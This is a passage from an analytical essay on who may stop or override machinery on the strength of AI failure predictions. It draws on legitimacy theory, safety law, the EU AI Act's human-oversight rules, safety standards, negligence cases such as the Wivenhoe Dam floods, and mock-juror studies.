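Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He asks what the powerful use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results can justify only what power is used for, so Lazar thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

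He argues that when power is used to govern, the people who authorise it must be able to find out whether its holders are using it properly, so the holders must be able to explain their decisions. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record. Since none of them can prove their right to give orders, the town has failed to give them authority. An operator who tells a contractor to stop work would have the same problem if nobody else had seen the rule that empowered her.

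Lazar's argument allows for cases where the compressor is about to fail and nobody has time to explain a model to the crew. He asks that the powerful be able to explain their decisions when called on, not that they explain each one as they make it. He also thinks they owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals affected. The explanation should establish which rule applied, what evidence supported the decision and who was responsible, but it need not cover the model's internal workings. A supervisor can provide this the next morning if the rule already existed and someone kept the record.

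Lazar also considers patients who would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He accepts opacity in this case because trials can verify the treatment, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. A safety stop is partly similar, since the crew and the company both want to avoid an explosion, but predictions of rare failures are hard to verify. An order to carry on is much less similar, because the company gains the output while the crew runs the risk. It is uncertain how far the rest of his argument applies to a plant, because he grounds the right to govern in democratic authorisation and crews don't usually elect their managers.

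### What people accept as legitimate

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine online surveys in the United States, each with 384 to 538 respondents. Respondents read 20 to 30 short scenarios in which a company's program chose adverts or music, removed videos, hired staff or settled insurance claims. They rated each decision's legitimacy on a slider from −100 to +100. The scenarios varied randomly in the type of decision and, in some surveys, in the outcome, the data used and the safeguards.

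| Change in the scenario | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Hiring or insurance instead of adverts or music | −47.2 |
| A bad outcome instead of a good one | −43.9 |
| Use of race instead of online activity | −46.6 |
| Use of the day of the week instead of online activity | −35.3 |
| A right of appeal instead of a notice that a computer decided | +4.5 |
| A yearly outside audit instead of that notice | −3.0 |
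| A professional overseer instead of that notice | −6.5 |
| An impact assessment instead of that notice | −6.6 |

These figures come from four separate surveys. In another survey, which varied both outcomes and safeguards, a bad outcome lowered the score by 27.4 points and an appeal raised it by 8.3, less than a third as much. Using a computer made little difference. Scenarios in which a person decided averaged −17.1, and comparable ones with a program averaged −20.7.

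If plant staff reacted the same way, their acceptance of a stop would depend partly on whether it proved needless, which is a good reason not to treat acceptance as proof that an order was rightful. But the respondents were judging decisions about consumers and job applicants, and none of them stood to lose a shift. The evidence from work is mixed. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes one field experiment in which people saw no significant difference in fairness between AI and human managers, and five studies in which people under an AI manager reported lower status and more negative emotions. Results on human oversight also conflict. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis with 164 participants, found that Dutch citizens considered algorithmic decisions less legitimate without human oversight.

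### Five conditions, and which of them can wait

Together, the arguments support five conditions for an order based on a prediction: a mandate, a validated model, notice, a way to contest the order, and review afterwards. Laws that require human oversight may add other conditions.

The mandate to order a stop has to exist before anyone uses it. It should name who may give the order and for which machine or group of people, because competence alone doesn't confer the right. If the stop rests on the model alone, engineers must first show that the model is reliable near the threshold in use and predicts the thing that matters. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) sets out similar questions for developers to answer before they build such tools. Until the model is validated, a warning could still justify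 an inspection, and an operator who hears a knock can stop the machine without any model. The crew also need to know the rule in advance.

The reasons for a particular stop can wait until the machine is safe. A challenge can wait too, as long as the stop is reversible and the company can compensate people for what they lose, such as a driver's pay. But if the same driver keeps losing shifts, he should get a hearing before he loses another, and someone other than his manager should probably hear the case. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes warehouses where workers with a complaint about an algorithm's decision had to plead with their manager. Later review should cover the warnings that nobody acted on as well as the stops.

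A crew ordered to keep running a machine despite a warning must be able to object before they go back to it, because a hearing the next day would be too late to prevent an injury.

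## What laws and technical standards permit

A crew's authority to stop a machine usually comes from company policy, but in some industries the law requires it. Rules for ships, aircraft, offshore oil platforms and Chinese mines let particular people put safety before output. Newer AI rules mostly give people authority over the system's predictions and recommendations, which is different from authority over the day's output at the compressor.

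### People who may put safety before output

A ship's master has one of the broadest powers of this kind. The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993), from IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, calls on every shipping company to establish in its safety management system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution. The code became mandatory from 1998 through SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. A manual published by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which runs research ships, describes the master's authority at sea as "supreme and overriding". The code also asks companies to designate someone ashore with direct access to top management, so that concerns about a ship don't have to pass through whoever manages its schedule.

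A written power is of little use if the shipowner can block it. Under another SOLAS rule, quoted by shipinspection.eu, owners, charterers and everyone else "shall not prevent or restrict the master" from making decisions the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea. The UK government's *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* contained a similar ban covering safe navigation. A US ship security regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 104.205*, specifically protects a master's refusal to load cargo, which directly overrides a production target.

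Under the US federal regulation *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must also tell controllers as soon as possible. Both rules let the pilot act before explaining, much as Lazar's argument would allow.

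US federal rules for scheduled airlines (14 CFR 121.533) make the pilot and a dispatcher on the ground jointly responsible for delaying a flight or releasing it for take-off. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it can't operate safely as planned, even if the other disagrees.

Regulations published in the eCFR require oil and gas companies operating offshore in US waters to give every worker the "authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is an imminent risk or danger. Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that the work stops safely. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority", who is in charge of the whole facility, determines that the danger has passed. That decision must then be recorded in writing.

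The same regulations require that everyone know who that senior person is, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is attached to a platform, one person must have ultimate authority over both. Companies must cover stop-work procedures in each new worker's orientation and keep the training records for two years. If a company's safety programme falls short, the regulator can fine the company or begin disqualifying it as an operator.

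China's State Council (2010), in *国务院关于进一步加强企业安全生产工作的通知*, a notice on workplace safety, called for mid-level staff (on-site shift leaders, team leaders and dispatchers) to have "direct decision-making power and command power" to order a stoppage and evacuation as soon as they meet danger. Under the same clause, those responsible face heavier legal penalties if a late evacuation leads to deaths or injuries. The clause includes no promise of protection from penalties for someone who evacuates a mine needlessly.

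The notice also requires mine leaders to go underground and come up with the workers. *煤矿领导带班下井及安全监督检查规定* (China's State Administration of Work Safety, 2010) turned this into a detailed rule for coal mines, with a leader underground on every shift. This changes the incentives described earlier, because a manager who would bear only 1% of the financial cost of a compressor failure has a much stronger reason to stop the machine if he is standing next to it.

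### When a warning counts as danger

None of these rules specifies a probability. Masters and pilots can rely on their own judgement, so a credible warning of a 5% risk may be enough for them to act. Offshore workers must be able to point to an imminent risk or danger, which the US regulations define as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

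Whether a 5% prediction for a gas compressor meets that definition depends on how the definition is read. The prediction is probably too low if a failure must be likely during the shift, but it may well be enough if the compressor only has to be in a condition that can kill people. Damage to property alone doesn't count, however likely it is, so the stop-work rule would not apply if the $20 million loss in the compressor example consisted entirely of wrecked equipment and lost sales.

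The Chinese notice puts early signs and present danger in separate clauses. Companies must run a monitoring and early-warning system, analyse their risks every month, and issue a warning and take precautions as soon as they find signs of an accident. The power to evacuate is in the next clause and depends on encountering danger. A model's 5% estimate looks more like a sign than a danger, so it would require the company to act but might not allow the shift leader to evacuate the site.

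Most workers on land have narrower rights. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work protects people who leave their workstation because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". This right lets a worker walk away from a compressor but doesn't extend to shutting it down. Under the directive, employers must also let workers take appropriate steps against such a danger when they can't reach a superior. In the United States, a general rule (29 CFR 1977.12) protects a refusal to work only if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time to go through the usual enforcement channels.

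A prediction is most useful when it arrives early enough for an orderly shutdown, but the earlier it arrives, the less imminent the danger looks. An operator who stops the compressor on a warning six hours ahead may save it and still have no legal protection. Companies can give operators broader rights, because the legal rights are minimums. A policy could allow any operator to stop the compressor when the predicted risk is above 2%, without having to argue that the danger was imminent.

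### Power over the model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

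Nobody has to comply with these two articles yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them shortly before that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months.

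Machinery left that second group. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the omnibus moved machines to a different part of the act's annex, so that specialist machinery rules govern the AI inside them. The examples used so far could therefore be treated differently. A fatigue model that helps decide who drives would probably be high-risk, because the act lists systems that allocate work on the basis of personal behaviour or traits. A model that protects a compressor on a public gas network might be too, as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The same model on a factory compressor could fall outside both articles.

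Even where they apply, the articles cover the risks of using an AI system, not the risk that a compressor's bearings will fail. When the model gives its 5% warning, Article 14 is meant to ensure that a manager who disbelieves it can disregard it, but the article gives a supervisor who believes it no power over the compressor. The stop button has the same limit. If the AI system controls the compressor, bringing the system to a halt in a safe state may well mean shutting the compressor down, but if the system only issues warnings, the button turns off the warnings and leaves the compressor running.

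Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present certain risks. Suspending a faulty warning model could make the plant more dangerous unless someone also stops the compressor or checks it by other means.

Article 14 also lets an overseer reject a warning as freely as an all-clear, though a missed failure costs this plant 50 times as much as a needless stop. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where a deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This protects people the system has wrongly identified. If the same rule applied to the compressor, one reluctant manager could block a stop.

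Deployers can largely decide how much authority an overseer needs, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act preserves their freedom to organise their own resources. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart can show that a supervisor reports to the plant manager without showing whether she may reject an AI recommendation during a night shift.

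### When the production target is inside the software

Overriding a model sometimes also means overriding a production target. Delivery software, for example, may assign a courier another job to meet a delivery time the platform has promised its customers. A dispatcher who cancels the job because the courier is exhausted overrides both the software's decision and the promised delivery time.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through apps. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and to give those people the competence, training and authority they need, including to override those decisions. It also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to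 write the directive into national law.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires only that overseers receive "the necessary support". The EDPS points out that operators may decline to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. An overseer at a delivery platform will have legal protection against those consequences, at least on paper, but someone who oversees a maintenance model at a chemical plant may have to rely on general employment law.

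### When a score is already a decision

A company could try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off on each output. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score, the company explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret.

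Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that it had produced only a probability and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan almost every time. The judges were worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, even though it could explain the score and the lender couldn't.

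The supplier of a fatigue model could be in SCHUFA's position if dispatchers removed nearly every driver the model flagged. The court didn't say what share of cases amounts to drawing strongly on a score, and it is unclear whether the effect of losing a single shift is significant enough. Losing shifts every week probably would be. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, but it similarly advises deployers to presume that a process is automated, and to oversee it accordingly, when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

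Article 22 of the GDPR makes pre-agreed triggers harder to use on people than on machines. A rule that takes every driver above a stated risk off the road is meant to remove the dispatcher's discretion, but this also makes the decision look automated. The company would then need one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent or authorisation in law. It would generally also have to let the driver contest the result and have a person review it. A trigger that shuts down a compressor involves no decision about an individual, so Article 22 doesn't restrict it.

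### When equipment may stop without asking

Factories had automatic stops long before they had AI. The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. Each system consists of sensors, a logic unit and a device that acts, such as a valve or circuit breaker. If a compressor's vibration passes a set limit, the logic unit cuts the power without anyone's approval, which engineers call a trip.

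Under the standard, engineers must keep the safety system separate enough from ordinary production control that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. After the safety system automatically stops the process, the process normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. Operators normally also have a manual shutdown that works independently of the logic unit. Anyone who bypasses the automatic trip to keep production going needs a procedure and other protection in its place. People who can authorise a bypass therefore share practical authority over shutdowns with those who set the trip limit.

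The standard also grades how reliable a trip must be. Suppose that a dangerous overspeed would occur once in 10 years without protection, and the company has decided to tolerate an accident once in 2,000 years. The trip must then cut the frequency by a factor of

(1/10) / (1/2,000) = 200.

It may fail on at most 0.5% of demands. That limit falls within safety integrity level 2, the second of four, which covers average failure rates from 0.1% to 1%.

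For sensors and valves, engineers can estimate this figure from component failure data and regular tests. A machine-learning model is harder to assess because it can miss a fault without any component breaking. If its track record were the only evidence, the model would have to catch 598 independent faults in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 200. A plant with one dangerous fault every 10 years would not see that many in its lifetime. Engineers could test the model on simulated faults, but someone would have to show that these resembled real ones.

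Standards bodies have been cautious for related reasons. IEC 61508, the parent standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety integrity levels. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that contains guidance but no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers can assess it under existing safety standards, can assess it with additional methods, or have no adequate way to assess it. The two organisations then began drafting TS 22440, a specification meant to set requirements. They also started work on ISO/IEC 42105, a standard for human oversight. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) lists it among several efforts to define human oversight. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess safety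 components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

A plant can let a prediction stop the compressor without waiting for all this. It can connect the model to the ordinary control system and leave the conventional trip unchanged, so that the model can add stops but never prevent one. The trip can still stop the compressor if the model misses a fault. IEC 61511 lets a company claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for protection by the ordinary control system, and the cautious course is to claim none for the model. The model will cause some needless stops, which the company can judge against its 2% threshold. The arrangement would still weaken protection if operators trusted the model and began to check the machine less carefully.

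In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) placed AI systems on a scale based partly on how much authority the human user keeps. The compressor examples in the table are illustrations.

| EASA level | Equivalent at the compressor | Authority left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Software shows the 5% risk | Full |
| 1B | Software recommends a stop | Full |
| 2A | Software carries out a stop under the operator's direction | Full |
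| 2B | Software decides and stops the machine while the operator supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Software runs the machine and alerts the operator when it needs help | Limited |
| 3B | Software runs the machine with nobody supervising | None |

The scale measures authority over the software, not authority to miss a production target. A user at level 1A has full authority to ignore the 5% warning but may have none to stop the compressor. In an aircraft, the same person usually has both kinds of authority, because the pilot in command has the final say over the whole operation. Level 3B would be hard to reconcile with a rule that gives a pilot the final say, such as the US one.

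### Whether a duty to oversee does any good

Ben Green made the best-known objection to oversight duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. People follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes flawed systems seem acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, similarly argues that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that it works.

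The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment that supports the first claim. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. The second claim is harder to test, since testing it requires knowing which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't have promised a human check.

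Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. He doesn't propose removing people and leaving the algorithms running. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) shows why evidence that oversight works may be slow to come. Checklists are simple but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while experiments with real overseers are expensive and depend heavily on context.

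Some researchers responding to Green accept the evidence but blame the conditions in which overseers work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A tired supervisor with an output bonus would lack at least two of these, and the employer could address both. Johann Laux (2023) proposes building distrust of overseers into institutions, for instance by requiring them to justify decisions and limiting how long they serve. These researchers disagree with Green largely about whether organisations will pay for such conditions once the law lets them claim that a human is in charge.

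Salgado-Criado draws a different conclusion from the same evidence and asks why the overseer must be human. He argues that someone who is ill, badly trained or under an unscrupulous manager may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. He also notes that when a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or maintenance company can be held responsible even though no person made the decision. The compressor's trip supports his case for hazards that a sensor can measure directly, but not for the knocking sound that no sensor picks up.

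Green's evidence of poor human judgement is a strong argument against letting people dismiss warnings freely, which is the power that Article 14 protects, but a much weaker one against letting them stop the machine. He was writing about government algorithms, many of which make predictions about people, and an overseer there has to tell good outputs from bad ones in both directions. An operator who may only add stops has an easier task. At the plant's 2% break-even probability, stopping on a hunch is worthwhile if one hunch in 50 is right, while a manager who cancels the model's warnings needs to be right more than 98% of the time.

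## Liability for stopping and for carrying on

When a manager cancels a warning that the compressor has a 5% chance of failing during a shift, the compressor will usually keep running. If it fails and injures someone, lawyers will ask what the manager knew. Most claims would be for negligence. The injured person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. A claim against the supplier of the machine or the software may instead rest on product liability, which generally requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness.

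### Four outcomes of one warning

| | The compressor would have failed | The compressor would have kept running |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor stops it | Nobody is hurt. Customers may claim for late delivery. | Customers may make the same claim. The employer may discipline her for the lost output. |
| The supervisor keeps it running | Injured people may sue the company and its suppliers. Regulators may fine or prosecute. The employer may dismiss her. | Nobody has an injury to claim for. A regulator may still penalise the company. |

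People outside the plant cannot tell a stop that prevented a failure from a needless one. If the contract promised a delivery date, a customer can claim for lateness whether or not the compressor was about to fail. The company's defence depends on the wording of the contract, and a clause that excuses only breakdowns may not cover a stop based on a 5% risk. The customer would sue the company, so the supervisor's own risk is discipline, which is unlikely if engineers open the machine and find a cracked bearing. Some rules, such as the US offshore rules, would protect her from discipline.

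If someone keeps a machine running despite a predicted failure and it doesn't break down, there is no loss to compensate under negligence law. But US law requires employers to protect staff from recognised hazards, and inspectors can fine a company for ignoring one even if no one has been hurt.

If the machine fails, the company is again the most likely defendant, because it is liable for its employees' negligence and is better able to pay. In most US states, injured employees receive workers' compensation without proving fault and in return generally can't sue their employer for negligence, so the lawsuits would come mainly from contractors, visitors and neighbours. Some states let employees sue if the employer knew that an injury was substantially certain, but a predicted probability of 5% falls far short of that.

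### What a warning proves

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is the cost-loss rule from the compressor example, except that a court decides which losses count. Stopping the compressor costs $0.4 million. If the whole $20 million loss were injury to other people, the expected harm at a 5% probability would be $1 million, so carrying on would be careless. If only $5 million of the loss were injury to other people, the expected harm would be $0.25 million, and the company could argue that stopping wasn't worth the cost.

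Juries seldom make this calculation, and they may think worse of a defendant who has. The economist Kip Viscusi found in 2000 that mock jurors tended to punish carmakers more heavily for having weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that writes down a 2% threshold should expect a lawyer to quote it in court.

Without a prediction, an injured contractor needs experts to establish what the company should have foreseen. A logged warning provides a probability and shows that the company had it in time to act. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that sells advice on the subject, describes arguments US employers should prepare for rather than settled law. The firm expects plaintiffs to argue that a company knowingly tolerated a hazard if its software kept flagging the same work area and nobody acted. In states that allow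 punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, it thinks such claims could reach tens of millions of dollars.

Plaintiffs can also demand old risk scores, alert logs and records of who changed the settings. If a manager turned down the alerts to reduce noise and recorded no reason, plaintiffs may call that wilful blindness. If the company used the software only at its most prominent sites, they may argue that it knowingly withheld protection from workers elsewhere.

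Ignoring an alert hurts a company much more than the lack of an alert helps it. Morgan Lewis says that an employer can't credibly claim it was absolved because its software gave no warning, since the duty to protect workers stays with the employer whatever tools it buys. One of its examples is a crane brought into a warehouse, an unusual condition that a model may not recognise as dangerous. A supervisor who can see the crane can't justify waiting for an alert.

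### The Wivenhoe Dam floods

The most thorough court test of liability for not acting on forecasts concerns an Australian dam and involves rainfall models rather than AI. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and holds back floods. These purposes conflict because stored water takes up room needed for floodwater. Releasing water before heavy rain makes room, but it can submerge rural bridges, and it wastes drinking water if the rain doesn't come. Like stopping the compressor, releasing water early means taking a modest loss to avoid a much larger one that may never happen.

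Four flood engineers ran the dam under a manual that put protecting the dam's structure first, then urban areas, then the bridges. The lake's normal full level was 67 metres. At 75.7 metres, the first of three emergency embankments would begin to wash away and release water uncontrollably, and at 80 metres engineers expected the dam itself to fail.

On 2 January 2011, the engineer on duty ended an earlier flood operation with the lake at 67.1 metres. The team started another on the morning of 6 January and began releasing water late the next afternoon. Extreme rain fell from 9 to 11 January. To save the dam, the engineers then had to release large volumes while the rivers downstream were also in flood. Releases from the dam made up between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at the last gauge above the city. The engineers had four-day rainfall forecasts throughout, but the flood victims said the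 engineers had based their releases on rain that had already fallen.

The owner of a flooded sports shop sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found the engineers negligent. It held that the manual required them to use forecasts to choose a strategy and guide releases, and to put limiting urban flooding ahead of keeping the bridges open. The judge described "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted" rather than mistakes made under pressure. He accepted an expert's simulation in which earlier releases kept the shop dry. He rejected much of the engineers' evidence as self-justifying reconstruction, because they had relied partly on situation reports and saved model runs to work out what they had been thinking.

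The court assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, which owned the dam; 30% to SunWater, which managed floods under contract; and 20% to the State of Queensland. Each employed at least one of the engineers. Seqwater and SunWater appealed. SunWater and the state then settled with the flood victims, which left Seqwater as the only appellant, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Maurice Blackburn.

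In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal dismissed the claim against Seqwater, partly because of a Queensland statute that protects public authorities. The trial judge had asked whether the engineers took reasonable care, but the appeal judges held that Seqwater was liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with its functions could properly consider it reasonable.

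The appeal judges' other main reason was that the manual didn't require the engineers to predict the lake's level as if they would release no water. The findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on that assumption, which gives higher predicted levels and so calls for stronger action sooner. Without it, the judges held, the evidence didn't show that a competent engineer had to adopt the strategies the trial judge preferred. They also found nothing negligent in closing the earlier operation on 2 January, when the lake was practically at its normal level and forecasters predicted no significant rain. Seqwater's engineers had followed a strategy set by the senior flood engineer, who worked for SunWater, and the judges did not consider following it a breach of the lower standard.

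Seqwater won even though the Court of Appeal rejected its argument that the manual called for decisions based on rain already on the ground. The court agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account, but this duty did not require them to take any particular action. The flood victims had to prove that no reasonably competent engineer could have acted as these engineers did, and a simulation of a better response was not enough to prove that.

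A private company with a compressor couldn't use the Queensland statute, but it could use much of the argument about the manual. If the plant's rules require a supervisor to "consider" the model's warnings, she can consider a 5% warning and keep running, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that no competent supervisor would have done so. If the rule is "stop above 2%", ignoring that warning is much harder to defend. A pre-agreed trigger protects a supervisor who stops, but it also exposes one who keeps running to liability, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording.

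Vague wording may not protect people from liability if several of them ignore the same warning. The Court of Appeal thought it artificial to divide the flood operation by shift, because the engineers had worked together. It said that on this basis all of them would have been liable for each breach. A night supervisor who inherits a warning from the day shift may be no less liable for having started later.

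### How mock jurors judge someone who disagrees with AI

Lawsuits over ignored AI warnings are only beginning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a report from September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Researchers have therefore relied on mock jurors, mostly asking them to judge doctors.

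Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The university and its partners then ran another experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the exact counts.

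| What the mock jurors read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| *Larger experiment* | |
| The radiologist missed it without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| *Smaller experiment* | |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, afterwards | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
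| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

When the AI raised no alert, the radiologist had only slight protection from liability until jurors learned the AI's error rate. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result removed most of the added liability for disagreeing with it, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from forming an independent opinion and how much from looking twice. If there is time, an engineer at the compressor could similarly record her own assessment before seeing the AI's score.

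Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

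Americans rated the doctor 5.45 on average when he accepted advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 when he rejected it. But a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from standard care, so the gap reflects both choices. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. The standard dose was rated 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points with either dose, more than the 0.29 points for departing from standard care. German physicians also rated the doctor lower for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so the penalty for disagreeing may not be limited to juries.

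These results apply only partly to a plant manager. In every version the patient was harmed, which corresponds to a supervisor who keeps the compressor running and sees it fail. Jurors were not asked to judge a needless stop. The radiology AI also flagged a bleed that was already there, whereas the compressor model gives a 5% chance of a future failure. Jurors who learned that 19 in 20 such warnings are not followed by a failure might be more forgiving, as the jurors in the study were when they learned about the AI's errors. But the radiologist gained nothing by disagreeing with the AI, while a manager who ignores a warning keeps the day's output, and a jury could treat that as putting money before safety.

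### When blame falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

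*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to Chernobyl's operators, to the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, and to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, since investigators had found that she was looking at her phone. Elish argues that focusing on such a person's mistake can hide the decisions that left one person to watch an unfinished system for hours.

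Studies partly support her. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. They could name more than one, and they were giving opinions about responsibility, not law. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone while an AI system left them six, four, two or one of six possible responses. They held the AI and its developer no more responsible when it left them one option than when it left all six. But people don't always blame the human more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

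At the plant, the person most exposed to liability is a supervisor who must acknowledge each warning on a screen but needs the plant manager's permission to stop work. The log records her name beside the 5% but not that she didn't get permission. Morgan Lewis advises companies to document safety decisions as human decisions and to ensure supervisors keep ultimate authority to stop work. This advice protects everyone if supervisors really have that authority, but if they have it only on paper, the documentation makes it easier to blame them.

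### Suing the software's supplier

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make suppliers easier to sue. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the machine or over the internet. The 1985 directive it replaces did not make clear whether software was a product. The new directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

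An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a supplier to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it fails to comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The supplier can rebut these presumptions. It remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply necessary safety updates, while the software is under its control.

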